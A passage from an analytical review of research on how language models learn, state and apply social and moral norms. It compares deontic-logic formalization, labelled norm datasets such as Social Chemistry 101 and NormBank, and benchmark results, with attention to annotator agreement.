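In one example, a supplier must keep a complaint open but may close it if the customer consents. In one experiment, a model made the prohibition on closing a complaint conditional on no exception applying. Horner and colleagues considered this condition unnecessary because separate permissions already cover the exceptions.

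Experts had formalized the test passages as 52 rules. The best overall result came from a version of GPT-4o that Horner and colleagues had trained on other parts of the code. It produced 45 rules, of which 41 had the same conclusion as an expert's rule and 36 also had the same conditions. Those 36 matches give a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. In this comparison, the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly but had more difficulty with conditions.

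Newer models would probably do better, but it is unclear what a perfect score would mean. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders formalized the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After they agreed on common terms, 26% to 53% matched in meaning. Experts who differ this much over a statute are unlikely to agree on a single correct formula for "it's rude to be selfish".

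Agreement on terms also matters because rules can only be combined in a proof if they use the same symbols. When a clause referred to another clause, the models invented a suitable term for complying with it, but didn't use that term when they formalized the other clause. When given a list of earlier terms, they reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. Social Chemistry 101 would be a much harder case because it has hundreds of thousands of rules by many writers and no shared vocabulary. Chanin and Hunter's embeddings are one way to handle this, but the matches are uncertain.

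Hand translation is hardly practical at that scale. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder gets through four or five pages of law a day and that burnout is a serious concern.

The choice of logic also matters. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared four logics on 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics. In one argument, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Respect for autonomy would normally count against treating the patient. But the patient is severely confused, so the refusal isn't an autonomous decision, and only the reason to treat remains.

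A language model translated the premises, the explanation and the conclusion into formulas, and a theorem prover checked whether the conclusion followed. If the proof failed, the model received the faulty step and could revise the explanation up to three times.

The best combination was GPT-4o with the logic KD, which succeeded on 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). First-order logic produced fewer syntax errors but considerably fewer proofs. In KD, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, while first-order logic needs an extra axiom for this. However, first-order logic did best on commonsense arguments.

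KD is standard deontic logic, which rules out conflicting obligations. It presumably worked on the bioethical conflicts because the explanations had already resolved them in words. KD also permits some strange inferences, such as from an obligation to mail a letter to an obligation to mail it or burn it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* counts that inference as wrong, as most people would. A valid proof in KD is therefore not always good reasoning about norms.

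Farjami and colleagues' success rate also shows only how often the model found an explanation that led to the conclusion, using formulas the model had written. A model could succeed by mistranslating a premise in a way that supports the conclusion. Failed proofs may be more useful. In the case of the feverish patient, one failure revealed that the original explanation had skipped a link between the lack of mental competence and the duty to treat, which a reader might also have missed.

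### Giving models the norms in plain English

A capable model may need only a clear statement of the norm, not formulas. Abrams and colleagues tested models on requests whose meaning depends on a norm. For example, Jordan is cooking and asks for "the mug" from Taylor, who is standing next to one clean mug and two dirty ones. Since people should cook with clean tools, Jordan must mean the clean one.

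The researchers wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object received or tied for the most votes. They then used templates to vary the objects and settings, which produced 9,000 scenes, with 1,000 for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms. In one of the conflicts, a hazard such as broken glass takes priority over dirty items.

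Twelve models answered under three conditions. The table shows their average accuracy and the results for three of them.

| What the model received | Average | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene | 44.22% | 56.98% | 42.58% | 33.71% |
| Description and Prolog | 44.08% | 59.62% | 51.41% | 12.01% |
| Description, Prolog and list of norms | 70.51% | 99.60% | 93.57% | 26.60% |

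The study used Prolog, a logic programming language, only to state facts about the scene, such as property(obj2, clean), and the models read these facts as text without running them. Adding the Prolog made no difference on average, though it helped a few models and made the smallest Llama perform much worse. The norms were written in ordinary English, and adding them raised the average by 26 percentage points. Because the study never formalized the norms, the Prolog result doesn't show that formalizing them is useless.

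The models had evidently failed mostly because they didn't consider the right norm, and the better ones could apply it once it was listed. The list may also have helped them resolve conflicts between norms. For example, Abrams and colleagues' norm for hazards includes the priority "prioritize cleaning up hazards over dirty items". These models are now out of date, and newer ones may need the list less.

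GPT-4.1's near-perfect score means that it followed the researchers' norms, which is not quite the same as understanding what people want. In the 51 scenes the researchers kept, only half of the human answers picked just the expected object. Agreement was barely above chance at best, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from −0.11 to 0.22 across norms. The model was also given the list, which was a large hint about which considerations would count in the test.

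Still, the result supports Savarimuthu and colleagues, who want software agents to keep norms in ordinary language. In their example, a child under three asks a robot for a large pair of scissors. The robot has some general norms and queries a language model to check whether fetching the scissors would violate them. It would, so the model suggests asking the child's mother whether safety scissors are all right. The robot then stores the more specific norm for next time.

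The language model recognizes a new case as an instance of a general norm, which is the hardest step for the formal systems, but it doesn't supply a proof that anyone could check. If the model misjudges the scissors, the robot stores the wrong norm and may apply it again without asking.

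## What models learn from the fields

A field adds information to a norm only if people agree on how to fill it in and a model can't already infer its value from the sentence. Each dataset's creators trained language models on its labels between 2020 and 2023. Those models are now outdated, but their scores are still useful evidence about the labels.

### Writing a rule to order

Forbes and colleagues trained each model on five exercises at once, which they made by hiding different parts of a Social Chemistry 101 record.

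| The model sees | The model writes |
|---|---|
| situation | rule |
| situation | labels |
| situation and rule | labels |
| situation and labels | rule |
| situation | labels and rule |

Some models worked with whole rules and their labels for category, moral foundation and agreement. Others worked with actions and their labels, including social judgment, cultural pressure and legality. Each label was added to the input text as a special symbol, which the models processed like a word. The symbol's initial representation came from the words in the label's name. For example, the symbol for "morality/ethics" began as the average of the model's representations of "morality" and "ethics".

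Let *s* be the situation, *r* the rule and *b* the labels. The last exercise in the table then breaks down into two of the others:

p(r, b | s) = p(b | s) × p(r | s, b)

A model can pick likely labels for a situation and then write a rule that fits them. Forbes and colleagues ran one test in which the models chose their own labels, and another in which they had to write rules to fit labels that a worker had assigned. The second test is harder because the model can't choose easy labels. Given the roommate's blender and the labels "bad", "legal" and "pressure against", a model might write "making noise while others are asleep".

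People then judged the output field by field. For comparison, Forbes and colleagues had them judge rules and actions drawn at random from the training data. The scores are micro-F1, which for a field with one answer is the share of matches.

| Field | Random rule, given labels | GPT-2 XL, given labels | Random rule, its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Moral foundation | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
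| Agreement with the rule | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Agency | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Social judgment | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Agreement with the judgment | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Does the person do it? | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the models, clearly used the labels for social judgment and cultural pressure, where it scored about twice as high as a randomly chosen rule. Its score for legality was higher, at 0.74, but is no evidence that it used that label, since a randomly chosen rule does just as well.

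A random rule can score well on legality because most everyday acts are legal. Suppose that 85% of actions were legal, 10% tolerated and 5% illegal (invented figures). Two labels drawn at random would then match 0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 73.5% of the time. The moral foundations probably have the same problem. A random rule could hardly score 0.75 on them unless the measure also counts agreement on foundations that don't apply, and most don't apply to any given rule.

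Before any training on the dataset, GPT-2 XL produced text that didn't resemble rules or actions, according to Forbes and colleagues. Yet an automatic classifier gave that text an F1 of 0.52 for matching the action labels, compared with 0.68 after training.

Much of the trained model's ability came from pretraining. A version trained only on Social Chemistry 101 still followed the judgment label slightly better than chance (0.36), but people rated the relevance of its rules at 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.20 for random rules and 2.65 for the full model.

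The table scores each field separately, so it doesn't show how often GPT-2 XL's output matched all the labels at once. That number would be more useful to anyone who wants to combine them.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The last column of the table comes from the test in which models chose their own labels. In that test, a random rule presumably keeps the labels its worker gave it, so its score would measure how often a second person chooses the same labels as the first, with no model involved.

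Forbes and colleagues don't describe it that way, but they say they expected random rules to be irrelevant to the situation and still "internally consistent". The other results also fit this interpretation. A second baseline took a rule from the most similar training situation, along with that rule's labels, and scored 0.64 for social judgment, 0.61 for cultural pressure and 0.48 for agreement with the rule. These scores are close to the random rule's, as expected if both baselines measure the labels themselves. The random rule scored only 0.04 on whether the person does the action, the one field that depends on the situation.

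If this is right, a second person chooses the same social judgment label about 60% of the time, and no model can be expected to do much better. GPT-2 XL's score of 0.51 then looks fairly good, since it is between two-thirds and four-fifths of the way from the score of a random rule to that of a human-written one, depending on which baseline is used.

Models did poorly on the agreement field. With given labels, none of them beat a random rule on this field, and even the original worker's label matched only 48% of the time, compared with 41% for an unrelated one. Galarnyk and colleagues found almost no consistency among 50 workers on the same question, so the models probably failed because the labels had very little pattern to learn.

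### Why a model can beat a person

Ziems and colleagues trained classifiers to fill in the fields of the Moral Integrity Corpus. The input was only the rule, except for reply alignment, where it also included the exchange with the chatbot. The table compares ALBERT, the better of their two models, with people.

| Field | Measure | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation severity | correlation | 0.59 | 0.30 |
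| Global consensus | correlation | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Reply alignment | F1 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Care | F1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Fairness | F1 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Liberty | F1 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | F1 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Authority | F1 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Sanctity | F1 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A small model from 2019 can predict one worker's severity rating more accurately than a second person can, without being a better judge of severity. Each person's rating reflects both what most people would say and that person's own habits, so two people's ratings can differ because of either person's habits. A model trained on thousands of ratings learns something like the average, so its errors come only from the first worker's habits.

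The correlation between two people's ratings, ρ, gives an estimate of how big this advantage should be. A perfect predictor of the part they share would correlate with either person's ratings at √ρ, which is √0.30, or 0.55, for severity and √0.17, or 0.41, for consensus. ALBERT reached 0.59 and 0.44. The squared errors for severity show a similar pattern. Averaging should halve the human error of 2.32 to 1.16, and ALBERT's was 1.01.

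So averaging explains nearly all of ALBERT's lead. The small remainder may come from ALBERT learning the workers' conventions, such as filing lies under loyalty. Ziems and colleagues put each exchange in only one part of the data, but the same 186 workers wrote the rules for both training and testing. ALBERT was presumably compared with the new annotators who labelled the rules out of context.

People beat the models by seven points on reply alignment, although Ziems and colleagues write that the models match or exceed human performance. This field matters most for applying norms, because it requires deciding whether a reply breaks a rule. Raters' habits affect it less than they affect other fields, because there is more often a right answer. A current model would surely beat ALBERT here.

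The models could write rules without any of the fields. When they received only the question and the chatbot's reply, people rated the relevance of GPT-2's best rules at 4.03 out of 5, the same as for the workers' rules. The best T5 model scored 4.02, though 28% of its rules were irrelevant.

### Does NormBank teach combinations?

Of these schemas, NormBank's most plausibly adds information that a plain sentence about a behavior lacks. Its constraints can specify whether the person in "drink coffee" is a customer or a barista on duty, which the phrase alone does not indicate.

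Ziems and colleagues trained three classifiers to label a behavior "expected", "okay" or "unexpected", given a setting and a list of constraints. The best, RoBERTa, had an F1 of 72.1% and an accuracy of 75.4%. The researchers conclude that models can learn norms that change as conditions are added.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Its pairs of setting and behavior never occurred in training, but its combinations of conditions could have. A model might have seen that a working waiter shouldn't eat a snack and then given the right answer about soda. This is sensible, and people do it too, but it requires only recognizing a familiar combination. The model could also have relied on single conditions. If "PERSON's age bracket is child" usually comes with "unexpected", a classifier can guess well without considering the other conditions. All three classifiers saw the full list,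 so the comparison doesn't show how much worse they would have done with one condition or none.

A real test would be to train a model on what waiters may do and on what people at work may do, withhold every example of a waiter at work, and then ask it about the waiter's soda. Because the two general norms don't determine the answer, the model would need information about restaurants to get it right, and it would have learned that elsewhere, not from the fields.

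In a second experiment, the models were given the setting, the behavior and the label, and wrote the constraints. People judged the results using the same questions they had answered about the workers' records.

| Who wrote the constraints | Constraints per norm | All can be true at once | Label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on NormBank | 1.62 | 100% | 46% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002), a few examples | 5.31 | 87.3% | 49% |
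| GPT-3 (davinci-003), a few examples | 2.34 | 95% | 61.1% |
| Workers | 2.68 | 82.5% | 55% |

BART's perfect consistency score is less impressive because it wrote only one or two constraints at a time (first column), and a single constraint can't contradict itself. One version of T5 averaged 1.02 constraints, so it rarely combined them. The fine-tuned models did well partly by avoiding combinations of constraints, which are what make NormBank distinctive.

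The later GPT-3 was given only a few examples, yet people accepted its records more often than the workers' records. Ziems and colleagues suspect that this is because its records covered typical cases, which are easier to agree on. For the question of when a homeowner is expected to leave the backyard gate open, GPT-3 added nothing to "homeowner", while BART added that the owner was working outside. This second condition makes BART's answer better.

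Finally, Ziems and colleagues checked whether training on NormBank helps with two other tasks, both from *Scruples*. In Dilemmas, a model picks the morally preferable of two acts, and in Anecdotes, it gives a verdict on a real-life story. The researchers compared NormBank with Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, and with CosmosQA, which is about causes and effects.

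| Task | No extra training | CosmosQA first | Social IQa first | NormBank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 64.3% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| Anecdotes | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 64.1% | – | 64.2% |

NormBank raised the score on Dilemmas from 64.3% to 71.1%, but Social IQa, which lacks NormBank's fields, raised it nearly as much, so the gain isn't good evidence that the fields helped. On Social IQa itself, questions about cause and effect helped as much as NormBank's 155,000 norms with roles and settings. The gain on Anecdotes is statistically significant but tiny. NormBank's content helped these models, but any decent collection of questions about people seems to have helped too.

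### What later users kept

Researchers who build on Social Chemistry 101 tend to use only the sentence, the action and the judgment. The delta-Rules-of-Thumb dataset is one example. Chanin and Hunter even replaced the workers' division into action and judgment with one produced by a parser.

In *TRUSTGPT*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) reduced the dataset's judgments to three answers (okay, good or wrong) and tested eight chatbots by asking them to choose one for each action. Because reasonable people can differ, they also reported a "soft accuracy" that accepts "it's okay" for acts labelled good or wrong. A chatbot that answered "it's okay" to everything would get a perfect score on that measure.

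The anticipated agreement field exists for this purpose. One could have accepted "it's okay" only where the worker thought people were divided. The field is noisy, so this might not have worked well, but it would at least have ruled out "it's okay" as a judgment of murder.

In *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, Lee and Goldwasser (2022) used the split between judgment and action to create opposing rules. They wanted to predict how 30 very active users of r/AmITheAsshole would judge a situation, and to explain each prediction with a rule the user seemed to hold. Many situations had rules on only one side, so they kept the action and swapped the judgment, turning "It is okay to not want to randomly make new friends" into a rule that it is not okay. This would have been harder to do reliably if the judgment and action had not been labeled separately.

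However, the rules barely improved the predictions. A model that used people's earlier comments had an F1 of 60.83, and adding the rules raised it to 61.05, well within the variation between runs. Lee and Goldwasser also used moral foundations, but they did so to pick out relevant comments by counting words from a dictionary, and did not use the foundation labels on the rules.

The agreement field has one later use, in Galarnyk and colleagues' comparison of models with groups of workers. It seems that the fields are mostly useful to people who study the annotators, while people who train or test models want the sentences.

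### Current models on an old field

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 to rate a sample of 400 Social Chemistry situations from "very bad" to "very good". The models' accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 56.8%. On Moral Stories, where a model picks the more moral of two actions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% and Llama 3.3 scored 74.8%.

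If a second person reproduces the judgment label only about 60% of the time, a score in the fifties is close to the best possible, so GPT-5's result doesn't show that it is poor at telling good from bad. The task is even harder than that comparison suggests, because the models rated a situation, while the workers had labelled the action in one particular rule about it. Labels are usually what limits the scores when a much better model loses most of its lead, and the gap between GPT-5 and Llama shrinks from 24 points on one benchmark to at most seven on the other.

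The same paper also tested structure more generally by having six OpenAI models judge 100 scenarios with and without four prescribed steps: name the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, then decide. The steps raised average accuracy from 53.8% to 60.8%. The benefit disappeared when the models had to stick to a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, instead of deciding for themselves which considerations mattered (54.0% without the steps, 53.4% with them).

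### Stating the norm

Abrams and colleagues ran the one fairly direct test of labelled conditions themselves, by adding Prolog facts to their scenes. On average the facts made no difference, while the list of norms in plain English did. The facts only repeated what the description already contained, which may be why they didn't help.

Newer work confirms that a stated norm helps a great deal. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a model into a simulated café, shop or post office whose inhabitants follow an arbitrary rule, such as staying out of a marked zone, reserving certain seats for people with a certain shirt color, or queuing in a zigzag. The model isn't told the rule. It can learn it only by watching others, making mistakes and seeing a red X appear on anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, it has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

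Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 55.3% of the test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% by itself and 90.7% when told the rule, while the best human players reached 88% without being told. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore follow such rules, and its failures came mainly from not discovering them. It learned hardly anything from other people's red X's, though it did learn from its own.

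*READING THE ROOM* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a debating club whose members share their reasoning only with newcomers who follow a hidden convention, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Even frontier models failed to pick up the convention when they only remembered earlier debates. Models did better with an extra component used only to make their messages follow the convention, though the improvement varied a lot by model and type of norm.

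Their models also copied habits that no one enforced. In one community, the only norm was to include a certain symbol, but members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The rule a model wrote demanded all four. Components that looked at which messages met with a refusal made this mistake less often. A separate slot for what happens to violators, like the "or else" in institutional grammar, would force a model to look for consequences, but nobody seems to have tried adding one.

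A large bank of norms may not help a model, even if stating the relevant norm does. Besides training a model to write norms for each question, Zhang and colleagues tried retrieving the three most similar entries from 2,016 stored norm texts and giving them to the answering model. On SafeWorld, the share of answers with at least one expected norm fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.9% or 49.1% depending on the search method. On CultureBank, it fell from 81.3% to around 50% or below. The stored norms came from the training data and often can't have fitted the question. A better-stocked bank would do less harm, but the system would still need a way to tell which norm applies.

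Fields such as setting and role could, in principle, narrow the search for relevant norms. For example, a NormBank record about waiters is easy to exclude when there is no waiter in the story. The studies of current models don't compare the same norms written as sentences and as records, so we don't yet know whether the fields would help with this search.

Zhang and colleagues found a use for one labelled distinction. To train their norm writer, they turned each norm into scenarios in which someone follows it, breaks it or hasn't acted yet. The model had to recover the same norm from all three. This distinction resembles Social Chemistry's field for whether a person performs the action, and training on it teaches a model not to mistake what people do in a story for what they should do. The system uses the label only in training, and its output is plain sentences. Zhang and colleagues gave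 these sentences to fourteen models, and the smallest benefited most.

### Fields in the scoring

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, reject fixed answers. They point out that Danes avoid small talk on trains unless the train is late, the kind of condition a multiple-choice question can easily leave out. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio program in which three guests advise listeners, had models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash write free-text advice, and compared it with the panel's. The advice from Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model, agreed most with the panel's.

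That comparison required splitting the advice into parts. One model extracts each suggested action and marks it as advised or not advised, so that "Do not buy this apple" becomes "Buy this apple" with the label "not advised". Another decides whether two suggestions involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. These parts are again fields, but models fill them in after the advice is written. The first model also solves the problem of the "avoiding" actions that Social Chemistry's workers left in their annotations, because it puts every action in the positive form and records the negation in a separate label.
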